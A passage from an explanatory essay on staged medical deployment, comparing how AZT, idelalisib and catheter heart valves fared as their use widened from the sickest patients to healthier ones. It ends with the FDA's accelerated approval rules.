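After the trial ended, the FDA let Burroughs Wellcome supply AZT to people who had survived Pneumocystis pneumonia. More than 4,000 people received it this way before the FDA approved the drug in March 1987. If they fared as well as the patients in the trial, AZT prevented about 500 deaths among them over 24 weeks. The approval covered only people with symptoms and either a very low CD4 count or a history of that pneumonia, so in practice this was a staged deployment.

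ACT UP, an AIDS protest group founded in New York in the same month that zidovudine was approved, demonstrated on Wall Street against slow drug approval and high prices, and in October 1988 protested outside the FDA's headquarters. Its members argued that someone with a year to live has little to fear from an unknown side effect, and that the patient, rather than a government agency, should decide whether to take the risk. They also objected to placebo trials in dying people, because producing the evidence meant that people given the placebo died.

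Critics thought the evidence for AZT was too thin. Itzhak Brook, who chaired the FDA committee that recommended approval, cast the only vote against it because the patients had not been on the drug for long enough. Others pointed out that doctors could easily guess who was taking AZT from its effects on the blood, which could have affected how they treated their patients. Many researchers also worried that if patients could get new drugs outside trials, few would join a trial, and nobody would find out which drugs worked. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's infectious disease institute, backed a compromise called the "parallel track", in which patients who couldn't join a trial would get the drug while the trial went on.

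The activists had the stronger argument for the sickest patients. One in seven patients on the placebo died within 24 weeks, so almost any plausible harm from AZT was smaller than the harm of waiting. Side effects and unblinded doctors are also unlikely to explain the difference between 19 deaths on the placebo and one on AZT. But the critics' complaint about short follow-up mattered a great deal once doctors started offering the drug to people who felt well.

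### Treating people without symptoms

AZT's success in advanced disease led researchers to ask whether it would do more good if people took it before their immune systems collapsed. A US trial, ACTG 019, enrolled 1,338 people with HIV who had no symptoms and whose CD4 counts were below 500 per microlitre of blood. (Healthy adults usually have 500 to 1,500.) After about a year on average, 33 of the 428 people on the placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 of the 453 on a low dose of AZT and 14 of the 457 on a high dose. The organisers stopped this trial early as well, in 1989. The next year the FDA extended its approval of AZT to people without symptoms whose counts were below 500.

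British and French researchers were already running a longer trial, Concorde, in people without symptoms. They assigned 877 people to start AZT at once and 872 to wait until they developed symptoms or, if their doctor thought it wise, until their CD4 counts stayed low. After three years, 92% of the immediate group were alive, compared with 94% of those assigned to wait, a difference that chance could easily explain. In each group, 18% had developed AIDS or died.

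Concorde compared early AZT with later AZT rather than with no AZT, and 418 of the people assigned to wait had started the drug by the end. But before they fell ill, people in the immediate group spent 81% of their time on AZT, compared with 16% in the deferred group. A difference that large should have revealed any large survival benefit from taking the drug early. Other trials of AZT alone in early infection also found no lasting benefit or longer survival, according to *When to start antiretroviral therapy*.

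### Why the early gain did not last

The main reason was drug resistance. HIV mutates quickly, and AZT attacked only one step in its life cycle, so resistant variants soon took over. The 1986 trial was too short to reveal this. *When to start antiretroviral treatment* notes that most patients on a single drug later developed AIDS illnesses again.

Resistance matters more when a drug is given to healthier people. Suppose a drug prevents 90% of deaths for one year and then stops working. It saves 27 out of 100 people in a group with a 30% risk of dying that year, but fewer than two out of 100 in a group with a 2% risk. If people in the healthier group later fall ill, the drug will no longer work for them. If they had waited to take it until their risk reached 30%, it would have saved 27 of them too.

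The healthier group also had less to gain. In Concorde, 6% of the people who deferred treatment died within three years, so even a perfect drug could have saved only six in every 100 over that time. AZT saved twice as many per 100 AIDS patients in 24 weeks.

Side effects also mattered more in healthier patients. *Past HIV-1 Medications and the Current Status of Combined Antiretroviral Therapy Options* attributes AZT's limited success to severe anaemia and liver problems. ACTG 019 showed that a lower dose delayed AIDS at least as well as a higher one and did much less damage to the blood, but even mild nausea or fatigue harms someone who felt well before taking the drug.

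CD4 counts proved a poor surrogate endpoint. People who started AZT at once had counts about 30 cells higher than those who waited, and the gap lasted for at least three years. Anybody judging AZT by CD4 counts would have concluded that early treatment worked. A low count predicts illness in untreated people, but a drug that raises the count slightly won't necessarily prevent it. Concorde's investigators warned against relying uncritically on CD4 counts to assess long-term treatment.

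Early treatment did prove beneficial once better drugs were available. From the mid-1990s, doctors combined three drugs, which made resistance rare in people who took them reliably. A later trial, START, enrolled 4,685 people with CD4 counts above 500 and assigned them either to start combination treatment at once or to wait until their counts fell to 350. In May 2015 the trial's safety board concluded that the question had been answered, according to *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy*. Serious illness and death were less than half as common among people who had started at once. AZT's results in the sickest patients had led people to overestimate its benefit for healthier ones, and its failure in that healthier group then made early treatment seem less promising than it was.

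AZT alone did have one success in people who were not yet very ill. In 1994 a French and American trial found that giving it to mothers late in pregnancy and during labour, and to their babies after birth, cut the risk of passing on HIV by two-thirds. *Prevention of mother–child transmission of HIV* calls this the first stunning success of HIV treatment, at a time when results for patients themselves were very disappointing. The baby's risk was concentrated in a short period, so it mattered much less that the drug's effect would wear off.

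### Idelalisib in relapsed leukaemia

Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia is a cancer of B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. It usually grows slowly, and the typical patient is 70 at diagnosis. Treatment generally works at first, but the cancer usually comes back, and each further treatment tends to work less well and for a shorter time. Idelalisib, made by Gilead Sciences, blocks the enzyme PI3K-delta, which passes on signals that help cancerous B cells survive and multiply.

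The trial that led to idelalisib's approval enrolled 220 patients whose leukaemia had returned and who were too ill for standard chemotherapy. They had already had a median of three treatments, 78% were at least 65, and 40% had moderate or worse kidney problems, according to *Therapeutic potential of new B cell-targeted agents*. Every patient received rituximab, an antibody that attacks B cells. Half also took idelalisib, and the other half took a placebo.

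The FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022) gives the final results. The cancer stayed under control for a median of 19.4 months with idelalisib and 6.5 months without. Of the 110 patients on idelalisib, 17 died, compared with 40 of the 110 on the placebo. The FDA treats the survival figures as exploratory because the company had not designed the trial to test survival. But patients on the placebo could switch to idelalisib when their cancer grew, which probably narrowed the gap in deaths.

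The early safety figures were milder than the later ones. When the trial's first results came out, the typical patient had taken idelalisib for only 3.8 months, and 40% of those on the drug had suffered a serious medical event, compared with 35% of those on the placebo, according to *PI3K Inhibitors in Cancer*. By 2016 the figures were 59% and 40%, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016). Patients on idelalisib had by then spent much longer in the study than those on the placebo, so part of the wider gap reflects the extra time in which serious events could occur.

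In July 2014 the FDA approved idelalisib with rituximab for patients with relapsed leukaemia whose other illnesses made rituximab alone a reasonable choice. On the same day it granted accelerated approval, a quicker route that requires later confirmation, for two related cancers, follicular lymphoma and small lymphocytic lymphoma. It based this second decision on a trial with no comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 54% and 58% of patients respectively.

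### Deaths in patients with milder disease

Gilead was also testing idelalisib as an addition to standard treatment in healthier patients. One trial enrolled leukaemia patients who had never been treated. Two others enrolled people with slow-growing lymphomas that had come back, usually after only one or two treatments. In March 2016 the independent monitors reported more deaths among patients taking idelalisib, and Gilead ended all three trials.

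The table lists these trials alongside the three in relapsed leukaemia, in descending order of death rate without idelalisib. Bendamustine is a chemotherapy drug, and ofatumumab is an antibody similar to rituximab.

| Patients | Other drugs | Deaths with idelalisib | Deaths without | Difference per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapsed leukaemia | Ofatumumab | 63 of 174 (36.2%) | 32 of 87 (36.8%) | 0.6 fewer |
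| Relapsed leukaemia (approval trial) | Rituximab | 17 of 110 (15.5%) | 40 of 110 (36.4%) | 20.9 fewer |
| Relapsed leukaemia | Rituximab and bendamustine | 53 of 207 (25.6%) | 70 of 209 (33.5%) | 7.9 fewer |
| Relapsed lymphoma | Rituximab and bendamustine | 27 of 320 (8.4%) | 9 of 155 (5.8%) | 2.6 more |
| Untreated leukaemia | Rituximab and bendamustine | 12 of 157 (7.6%) | 4 of 154 (2.6%) | 5.0 more |
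| Relapsed lymphoma | Rituximab | 10 of 191 (5.2%) | 1 of 95 (1.1%) | 4.2 more |

*Differences come from unrounded rates.*

In the three trials where more than 30% of patients died without idelalisib, the drug reduced deaths or made no difference. More patients died with idelalisib than without it in the three trials where the death rate without the drug was below 6%. The halted trials recorded few deaths because they ended early. In the untreated leukaemia patients, the death rate was about three times as high with idelalisib, but the data are consistent with anything from a slightly higher rate to one ten times as high. Chance could explain the difference in each lymphoma trial taken alone.

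Most of the extra deaths came from infections and lung failure. According to the EMA, 31% of previously untreated leukaemia patients taking idelalisib had a serious infection, compared with 9% of those not taking it. In the lymphoma trial with rituximab alone, the figures were 18% and 1%.

### Were healthier patients more vulnerable?

Some doctors had expected trouble. MDedge's *Upfront idelalisib carries high risk acute liver toxicity* reported on 24 leukaemia patients who took idelalisib as their first treatment at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Twelve developed acute liver damage within about 28 days, and four more did later. Benjamin Lampson, who presented the results, suggested that the patients' own immune systems were attacking their livers. Shortly before the trials ended, The ASCO Post's *Severe toxicities seen in younger patients receiving front line idelalisib* quoted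 one of the investigators advising particular caution in "younger, more immunocompetent, and less pretreated patients".

The proposed mechanism involves regulatory T cells, which keep the immune system from attacking the body's own tissue. These cells need PI3K-delta to survive and work, so idelalisib weakens them along with the cancer, leaving other T cells freer to attack the liver, bowel, lungs and skin. A patient who has had several rounds of chemotherapy may have too few working T cells to do much damage, while an untreated patient has plenty.

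Figures in *Autoimmune Complications in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia in the Era of Targeted Drugs* show the same pattern for the bowel. Severe diarrhoea or bowel inflammation affected 42% of older, previously untreated patients. Among the relapsed patients in the approval trial, 16% had severe diarrhoea and 8% had severe bowel inflammation. Lung inflammation showed the opposite pattern, affecting 3% of the untreated patients and 10% of the relapsed ones. These comparisons are between separate trials, so differences in how long patients took the drug could also explain the results.

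This explanation doesn't easily account for the deaths, which came mostly from infection, because an overactive immune system doesn't obviously make people catch more pneumonia. Idelalisib also reduces infection-fighting white cells and impairs some immune defences, which could cause infections in anybody. In the leukaemia trials, only 8% of the idelalisib patients with a severe infection also had severe bowel inflammation or diarrhoea at the time, according to the EMA. That share was under 1% in the comparison groups, so the two problems may be linked in some patients, but in most they were not.

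The EMA's reviewers concluded that idelalisib was as toxic to untreated patients as to relapsed ones, but that untreated patients were so unlikely to die of leukaemia in the short run that there was almost no benefit to offset the harm. They also blamed the addition of bendamustine, which the licence did not cover.

The net-benefit rule can reproduce this explanation. Two of the trials in the table added idelalisib to the same pair of drugs, rituximab and bendamustine, in patients with relapsed and untreated leukaemia respectively. Suppose that idelalisib prevents a share e of the deaths that would happen without it and causes h deaths per 100 patients, and that both numbers are the same in the two trials. Then

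33.5 × e − h = 7.9

2.6 × e − h = −5.0

so e is about 42% and h about 6. With those values, the drug would do more good than harm only in groups where more than about 15% of patients would otherwise die during the period.

Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so a better test is whether the values predict the results of other trials. For the two lymphoma trials they predict 3.7 and 5.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. The actual figures were 2.6 and 4.2, which is close given how few people died. The predictions are much less accurate for the other two trials in relapsed leukaemia, at about nine lives saved per 100 in each, when the actual figures were 21 and almost none. The companion drugs differed, and deaths in the relapsed trials were counted over a longer period, so the exercise shows only that a constant harm could explain why the drug helped some groups and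 harmed others.

The EMA's data also contain evidence that the harm was not constant across patient groups. The reviewers thought the first month of treatment gave the fairest comparison, because patients in different trials had then taken the drug for the same length of time. In that month, 15 of the 156 previously untreated patients on idelalisib had a serious infection, compared with 3 of the 154 on placebo. Among relapsed patients taking the same combination, the figures were 10 of 207 and 12 of 209, so there was no excess. The drug is unlikely to have prevented many infections within a month by controlling the cancer, so that benefit probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The numbers are small, but they suggest that healthier patients were more vulnerable, at least at the start.

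There is a similar hint in the relapsed trial. Among patients who had had only one earlier treatment, seven died during the study on idelalisib and one on the placebo. Among those who had had four, 12 died on idelalisib and 14 on the placebo. But the EMA's reviewers looked for a consistent link between earlier treatment and risk across all the trials and did not find one.

### What regulators did

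The European Commission asked for a review of idelalisib on 11 March 2016. As a precaution, the EMA advised doctors not to start the drug in leukaemia patients who had not yet had any treatment. European rules had allowed its use in untreated patients whose cancer cells carried a 17p deletion or a TP53 mutation, genetic faults that make chemotherapy work poorly. In July the agency allowed it again for these patients, but only if they could not have any other treatment.

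That decision relied on extrapolating from a sicker group. In the approval trial, relapsed patients with these faults had done very well on idelalisib. The halted trial included only 38 untreated patients with them. Two of the 18 on idelalisib had died or seen their cancer grow, compared with eight of the 20 on the placebo. That is encouraging but proves little. The EMA's advisers agreed that a proper trial would be impractical, because there were too few patients and other good drugs existed. So the agency kept the drug for those with the worst prognosis, which follows from the net-benefit rule if the harm is the same for everyone.

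To reduce the harm, the agency's new rules also required antibiotics against Pneumocystis pneumonia and regular blood counts for every patient. Across five leukaemia studies, 2 of the 387 idelalisib patients who had received such antibiotics developed this pneumonia, compared with 20 of the 364 who had not. Doctors had chosen which patients got the antibiotics, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Pneumocystis pneumonia accounted for only a small share of the serious infections, so preventing it could not have closed the gap in deaths.

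In the United States, the FDA added a warning against using idelalisib as a first treatment. The lymphoma approvals were harder to handle because Gilead was supposed to confirm them with two of the trials that had just ended. The FDA asked for a new trial to find a safer dose, but Gilead closed it after recruiting 96 patients and gave up the lymphoma approvals in early 2022, as *Clinical Trials Portfolio and Regulatory History of Idelalisib in Indolent Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* recounts. By then, idelalisib had been on sale for these cancers for over seven years without a completed placebo-controlled trial in them.

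By then three similar drugs, duvelisib, copanlisib and umbralisib, were raising the same worries. In six randomised trials of the four drugs, the FDA found signs of worse survival even though the drugs appeared to hold the cancer back. It called this pattern unprecedented in cancer medicine. Its staff blamed the drugs' toxicity, and thought companies had chosen doses too close to the highest patients could tolerate. In idelalisib's early studies, for example, a lower dose had also shrunk tumours. They also criticised approvals based on trials with no comparison group, since doctors in such trials can't tell whether an infection came from the drug or the cancer.

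In April 2022 the FDA's cancer drug advisers voted 16–0, with one abstention, that future PI3K inhibitors should go through randomised trials, according to AJMC's *PI3K inhibitors face challenges in hematologic malignancies*. The companies had withdrawn duvelisib's approval for follicular lymphoma the previous December, and umbralisib's approvals ended in May 2022.

Duvelisib, a drug of the same class as idelalisib, also raised doubts about the benefit to the sickest patients. Its main trial enrolled people with relapsed leukaemia, who should have gained the most and were much like those for whom idelalisib had seemed so effective, but it showed no survival gain. After five years of follow-up, 80 of the 160 patients on duvelisib had died, compared with 70 of the 159 on ofatumumab. Chance could explain the difference, and the comparison is hard to interpret because many patients in the ofatumumab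 group later switched to duvelisib.

### Shrinking benefit and growing harm

AZT became less useful in healthier people mainly because its benefit shrank. The people in the Concorde trial had a lower risk of dying to begin with, and the drug lost its effect to resistance before their risk rose. Idelalisib's benefit also shrank because healthier patients had a lower risk of dying, but its harm was at least as large in them and, judging by the first month of treatment, probably larger.

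Longer follow-up of the sickest patients would have given more warning about AZT than about idelalisib. Resistance to AZT develops in sick patients too, so researchers who followed the first group for a few more years would have seen the drug stop working. In idelalisib's approval trial, 24% of the placebo patients had a serious infection, which made extra infections from the drug easy to miss. Among the untreated patients, only 9% of the comparison group had one, and the extra infections were obvious within months.

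The FDA approved AZT for people without symptoms in 1990, based on about a year's results and four years before the full Concorde report. Doctors therefore had official backing to prescribe it to large numbers of people who probably gained nothing from it. Gilead, by contrast, tested idelalisib in healthier patients before any regulator had approved it for most of them, so the harm fell mainly on the 668 people who received the drug in the three halted trials.

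## Heart valves by catheter: from inoperable to low-risk patients

Zidovudine and idelalisib both disappointed when doctors moved them to healthier patients. Doctors also moved from sicker to healthier patients with replacement heart valves delivered by catheter, a thin tube threaded through a blood vessel, and the results were much better. But the valves might wear out over time, a harm that would develop too slowly to show up in the first patients.

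The aortic valve is the heart's outlet to the rest of the body. In aortic stenosis, calcium builds up on the valve, usually in old age, until it barely opens. *The development of transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR)* (Cribier, 2016) reports that about 60% of patients survive for one year after symptoms appear, and 32% for five. *Technical Aspects and Development of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* notes that no drug improves these odds. Surgeons can replace the valve while a heart-lung machine takes over the patient's circulation. Fewer than 5% of good candidates die from the operation, and the rest return to a normal life expectancy. The operation is much more dangerous for very old or ill people, and at least a third of patients with symptoms were never referred for surgery.

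Alain Cribier, a cardiologist in Rouen, France, had tried widening the valves of such patients with a balloon in the 1980s, but the valves soon narrowed again. He then proposed folding a new valve inside a metal frame, threading it to the heart and expanding it inside the old one while the heart kept beating. This is transcatheter aortic valve replacement, or TAVR. In 1994 his team showed on 12 diseased valves from autopsies that a frame would hold. Every company he approached turned him down. Their experts warned of strokes, blocked arteries, leaks and valves that would not last, and Cribier recalls that the project looked like the "most stupid ever proposed". He and three partners founded their own company in 1999 and tested more than 100 valves in sheep.

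The first patient, treated on 16 April 2002, was a 57-year-old man in shock from heart failure. Surgeons could not operate on him, and an emergency balloon treatment had failed. His heart recovered remarkably after he received the new valve, but he died four months later from complications of a leg amputation, which Cribier considered unrelated to the valve. The team then treated 38 more patients who were close to death. The procedure succeeded in 80% of them, but a quarter had substantial leaks around the valve, a sign that the only available size was too small for some hearts. Several died of their other illnesses within weeks or months. One lived for six and a half years with a valve that still worked.

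### Four trials, each against a stronger alternative

Edwards Lifesciences, a US maker of heart valves, bought Cribier's company in 2004 and sponsored a series of randomised trials called PARTNER. Doctors sorted patients by their chance of dying within 30 days of open surgery. That chance is also a fair guide to how much danger the disease poses, because patients who can't have surgery are left with a failing valve. Low-risk patients have the same disease, but they can have a good operation.

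The table draws on a summary by SCAI, a professional society for doctors who treat the heart by catheter.

| Trial and year of results | Patients | Alternative | Catheter valve | Result, TAVR compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER B, 2010 | 358, inoperable | Drugs and balloon treatment | SAPIEN | Deaths within a year: 30.7% and 50.7% |
| PARTNER A, 2011 | 699, high surgical risk | Open surgery | SAPIEN | Deaths within a year: 24.2% and 26.8% |
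| PARTNER 2, 2016 | 2,032, intermediate risk | Open surgery | SAPIEN XT | No significant difference in deaths or disabling strokes at two years |
| PARTNER 3, 2019 | 1,000, low risk | Open surgery | SAPIEN 3 | Death, stroke or return to hospital within a year: 8.5% and 15.1% |

The first trial succeeded despite serious harm from the procedure. The American College of Cardiology's *Placement of Aortic Transcatheter Valves (Cohort B)* reports that 5.0% of TAVR patients died within 30 days, compared with 2.8% of the other patients, although chance could explain that difference. Major strokes affected 5.0% of TAVR patients and 1.1% of the others, and major blood vessel damage affected 16.2% and 1.1%. But the patients, who were 83 on average, were in so much danger from their own valves that TAVR still saved 20 lives per 100 patients treated within a year. The summary warned doctors against using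 TAVR too eagerly in lower-risk patients.

Cohort A was a harder test for TAVR because surgeons could operate on its patients. Its organisers therefore designed it to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. TAVR met that standard. It caused more damage to blood vessels than surgery (11% against 3.2%) but less major bleeding (9.3% against 19.5%). Strokes were about twice as common after TAVR (5.1% against 2.4% at one year), though chance could explain the difference. A competing valve, Medtronic's CoreValve, did better in a separate high-risk trial, where 14.2% of its patients died within a year, compared with 19.1% of surgical patients.

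Among low-risk patients, there were few deaths left to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *Placement of Aortic Transcatheter Valves 3* (2019) reports that 2.9% of surgical patients in PARTNER 3 died or had a disabling stroke in the first year, compared with 1.0% after TAVR. Even a perfect valve could have spared only about three in every 100 patients from death or disabling stroke. A valve that killed 5% of low-risk patients within a month, as the first trial's valve may have done to its patients, would have caused more harm than good, although some of those early deaths reflected the first patients' frailty.

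Much of the advantage in the low-risk trial was a quicker and easier recovery. TAVR patients typically spent three days in hospital, compared with seven for surgery patients. Within 30 days, 5.0% of TAVR patients had developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 39.5% of surgery patients.

This change of comparator is easy to miss in the sequence of successes. PARTNER B showed that replacing the valve by catheter was better than leaving the old one in place. It did not test whether catheter replacement was better than surgery, which was the question that mattered to a fit 70-year-old. Applying its benefit of 20 lives saved per 100 patients to the next group would have been a mistake even if both groups had responded to the valve in the same way.

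### A better valve at each stage

TAVR changed between the stages, partly in response to what went wrong, whereas models of staged deployment assume that the intervention stays the same while knowledge about it grows. Doctors had to push the first SAPIEN valve through a tube 7 to 8 millimetres wide, which often tore arteries. The SAPIEN XT fitted through a narrower one. Makers also added sizes and covered more of the frame with fabric to reduce leaks. Moderate or severe leaks around the valve affected 11.8% of patients after 30 days in PARTNER B and 0.6% after a year in PARTNER 3. Strokes within 30 days also fell, to 0.6% in PARTNER 3. Healthier patients and more practised doctors must account for part of these improvements, but the trials can't separate the causes.

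High-risk patients therefore helped later patients by making a better device possible, as well as by supplying information. They bore the complications of a crude device that was still much better than nothing, and engineers used that experience to build one good enough for people who had an alternative.

A redesigned valve has no record of how long it lasts. SAPIEN XT passed its two-year test in intermediate-risk patients, but after five years it had deteriorated about 2.5 times as often as surgical valves, according to *The 2020 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) Guideline*. The American College of Cardiology's *PARTNER 2A, P2S3i Registry* (2026) reports that after ten years SAPIEN XT recipients also had higher rates of death and repeat procedures than surgical patients. The newer SAPIEN 3 did about as well as surgery over ten years, but that result came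 from matching patients in a registry with surgical patients in a trial, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

### Harms slower than the patients' remaining lives

Tissue valves wear out. *Outcomes Beyond 10 Years After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation in High‐Risk Patients* (Dietze, Richter and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of surgical valves have found deterioration in 7% to 30% after ten years, depending on the definition. Doctors could learn little about this from TAVR's first patients because most of them died too soon. In PARTNER B, 71.8% of those who received the valve had died within five years, compared with 93.6% of those who did not. The American College of Cardiology called these results sobering and pointed to the number of deaths from causes other than heart disease.

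Dietze and colleagues traced 1,825 patients, mostly at high or prohibitive surgical risk, who had TAVR in Leipzig between 2006 and 2012. Of these, 59.9% had died after five years, 84.0% after nine and 92.8% after twelve. Only 56 had a complete heart scan nine or more years after the procedure, and five of them had valves that had deteriorated. That is encouraging, but these 56 were younger and healthier than the rest at the start, and the researchers could not examine the valves of people who had died.

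These deaths can greatly reduce the number of late valve failures that doctors see. Suppose a type of valve has a flaw that causes no trouble for eight years and then makes one in ten fail during the ninth. Doctors implant it in 1,000 high-risk patients who die at the rate seen in Leipzig, and in 1,000 low-risk patients who die at roughly the rate seen in PARTNER 3. After eight years, about 200 of the high-risk patients and 750 of the low-risk patients would still be alive, so the flaw would cause about 20 failures in the first group and 75 in the second.

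The 20 failures would hardly affect the case for treating the high-risk group, since the valve saved about 200 of those 1,000 people in the first year. The 75 failures in the low-risk group would matter more, because the valve's main advantage for those patients is a faster recovery. They would also be hard to predict from the first group's results. The Leipzig doctors had scans from only 37 patients at nine years. With a failure rate of one in ten, those scans would show about four failures. Even if they showed none, the true rate could still be as high as 8% by the rule of three.

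The estimated failure rate also depends on how statisticians count failures. Cumulative incidence divides the failures by everyone who received a valve, which gives 2% for the high-risk group. The Kaplan–Meier method sets aside patients who die, and so estimates how often valves would fail if nobody died first, which gives 10%. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* describes expert groups' advice to use cumulative incidence, which more accurately predicts what will happen to patients like those in the study. But the 2% would badly mislead somebody who expects to live another 20 years. Even the 10% could be too low, because surgical valves deteriorate faster in younger people, and *Evolving Indications of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* considers it likely that catheter valves do too.

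Unlike with zidovudine, following the first patients for longer would not have solved the problem, because most of them had died within nine years. Researchers had to put the valve in people likely to outlive it and wait for the results.

### Seven years in low-risk patients

PARTNER 3's results have so far been reassuring. After seven years, 34.6% of TAVR patients and 37.2% of surgical patients had died, had a stroke or returned to hospital for a related problem. TAVR's early advantage had largely faded. Valves had failed in 6.9% of the TAVR group and 7.3% of the surgical group. Slightly more TAVR patients had died (19.5% against 16.8%), but chance could explain the difference.

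After seven years, doctors could examine the valves of 537 of the 948 low-risk patients (57%), according to the American College of Cardiology's *PARTNER 3*, whereas scans were available for 90 of 1,825 patients (5%) in Leipzig. *PARTNER 3* also reports that blood clots impaired the valve in 5% of TAVR patients and 1% of surgical patients, although few of these valves went on to fail. Leaks around the valve, mostly mild, affected 17% of TAVR patients and 2% of surgical patients, according to NEJM Clinician.

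MedPath's *PARTNER 3 trial shows TAVR maintains equivalent outcomes to surgery* reports seven-year follow-up for 92.7% of TAVR patients and 86.1% of surgical patients. The investigators found some of the missing deaths in public records, but those records did not cover strokes or hospital stays. If the surgical patients who dropped out did unusually well or badly, the comparison is biased by an unknown amount. The 14% of surgical patients lost to follow-up is large compared with the difference in outcomes between the two groups, which was less than three percentage points.

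The other big low-risk trial, Evolut Low Risk, tested Medtronic's valves in 1,414 patients and produced the first warning. Cardiovascular News' *Evolut Low Risk investigators probe increasing reintervention rate beyond six years* reports how many patients needed another procedure on their new valve.

| Years since the procedure | TAVR | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
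| 5 | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 9.8% | 6.0% |

The trial's four-year results slightly favored TAVR. Leaking valves account for all of the later gap. By year seven, 5.6% of TAVR patients had needed another procedure because of a leak, compared with 1.6% of surgical patients, while the rates for narrowed valves were almost equal. Sticchi notes in *Six-year outcomes after transcatheter vs surgical aortic valve replacement in low-risk patients* that the seven-year figures cover only 76% of the TAVR patients and 70% of the surgical ones, because the others had not yet reached that point or had dropped out. The investigators also decided on the seven-year analysis after noticing the rise at six years, and patterns tend to look stronger than they are when they prompted the analysis.

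Deaths did not differ significantly, at 27.7% after TAVR and 23.9% after surgery. The death rate was also numerically higher after TAVR in PARTNER 3. Patients in both trials are due to be followed for ten years.

### The dispute over implantation technique

After placing a valve, doctors sometimes inflate a balloon inside it to make it fit more snugly. Laboratory tests showed that a balloon wider than the valve's waist can damage the leaflets where they join the frame. Medtronic changed its instructions in 2020 to warn against this, after the trial's patients had received their valves. If oversized balloons caused the leaks, doctors who follow the new instructions can largely avoid them.

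The trial supports this explanation only in part. Among patients whose doctors had used an oversized balloon, 9.3% needed another procedure for a leak, compared with 4.7% of the other TAVR patients. But even 4.7% is about three times the surgical rate. If the rate had been 4.7% across all TAVR patients, the gap between TAVR and surgery would have shrunk by less than a quarter.

Aakriti Gupta and David Cohen, in an editorial on the trial, add that doctors use balloons when a valve hasn't opened well, often because of awkward anatomy. Balloon use may therefore be partly a sign of a difficult case rather than a cause of failure. Another commentator, Ziad Ali, warned against blaming any one valve size or model. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Medtronic Clinician Update on New Evolut Valve Data* (2026), Medtronic wrote to doctors that the results showed the importance of its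 existing instructions, including those on balloons, and recommended yearly scans. The company has an interest in that reading. It also owned the trial's database and did the statistical analysis, although the investigators say they were free to interpret and publish the results.

The valves in the trial are no longer sold in the United States. Medtronic's newer models may last longer, but it will take years to find out.

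A repeat procedure can be serious. Of the 60 TAVR patients who needed one, 65% had the valve removed by open surgery, which many had hoped to avoid. Two of the 60 died within 30 days. In a wider registry of such removals, 13.1% died. Still, more than 90% of TAVR patients had needed no further procedure after seven years, and a 74-year-old could reasonably accept the risk in return for an easier recovery. The trade-off is much less favourable for a 60-year-old.

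### Younger patients and milder disease

Staging the trials by surgical risk left TAVR largely untested in younger patients. The average age in both low-risk trials was in the early to mid seventies, and only 7% of PARTNER 3 patients were under 65. That trial also excluded people born with a two-leaflet aortic valve. European guidelines nevertheless lowered the recommended age for TAVR in 2025. Walter (2026), in *Heart surgery outperforms TAVR in new 5-year study of young, low-risk patients*, reports that in-hospital results were slightly better with TAVR, but that surgery had important advantages after five years.

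Doctors are also extending TAVR to people whose valves are only moderately narrowed, who are usually monitored with a scan every year or two. Généreux, Makkar and colleagues (2026), in *TAVR in Patients with Moderate Aortic Stenosis with At-Risk Features*, randomly assigned 744 of them to TAVR or continued monitoring. Within two years, 16.7% of the TAVR group had died or had a heart-failure event, compared with 23.9% of the monitored group. The whole difference came from heart failure, as 8.4% of the TAVR group and 7.3% of the monitored group died.

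Monitoring is an easier comparator to beat than surgery, since most monitored patients start without a new valve. Patients and doctors also knew who had received a new valve, which could have influenced how readily they recorded heart-failure events. The patients were 78 on average, and two years is too short to show whether a valve implanted earlier in the disease will last long enough.

### What the sequence achieved and what it cost

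TAVR is the strongest precedent for starting with high-risk people. The first patients had a strong reason to accept an unproven valve for their own sake, and a randomised trial confirmed that they benefited. Later groups did not have to assume that those results applied to them, because each had its own trial comparing TAVR with the best alternative available to them. Low-risk patients also lost little by waiting, because they could have surgery, which few of them died from.

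The final step still went further than the evidence on durability. The FDA extended TAVR to low-risk patients in 2019, mainly because of results at one or two years. The signal from Evolut emerged in 2026, after doctors had used TAVR in low-risk patients for seven years. The FDA could, for example, have approved it only for low-risk patients over 75 until the long-term results arrived. That would have limited the harm from a valve that wore out early, but it would also have denied a quicker recovery to many people in their sixties and early seventies.

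Approval for low-risk patients came 17 years after the first patient was treated, and the four PARTNER trials enrolled about 4,100 people. PARTNER B assigned 179 people to go without the valve, and about 36 more of them died within a year than would have died with it. European regulators had cleared the first catheter valves in 2007, four years before the FDA, based on studies without a randomised comparison. European patients who could not have surgery therefore had access to the valve years earlier, but the American trial proved that it saved lives.

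Early TAVR was also expensive. Each hospital admission for TAVR in PARTNER B cost $78,540 in 2010 dollars. Savings on later care offset part of this cost, and each extra year of life cost about $50,000, close to a common American benchmark for good value. By the time of the low-risk trial, the hospital stay cost $47,196 with TAVR and $46,606 with surgery.

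## Licences that start narrow and widen

TAVR moved from dying patients to fit ones without a regulator planning the sequence. Its makers proposed the trials one at a time, and the FDA ruled on each new group as the results came in. Regulators have also tried to plan such a sequence in advance. They first license a drug for the patients with the strongest reason to accept an unproven treatment, impose duties on the company that sells it, and decide later whether to widen, maintain or end its use.

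### Accelerated approval

In 1992, after years of protest by people with AIDS, the FDA wrote rules for accelerated approval of drugs that treat serious illnesses and improve on existing treatments. A company normally has to show that its drug helps people live longer, feel better or function better. Under accelerated approval it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or, for the chikungunya vaccine, antibody levels, that is "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't run it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

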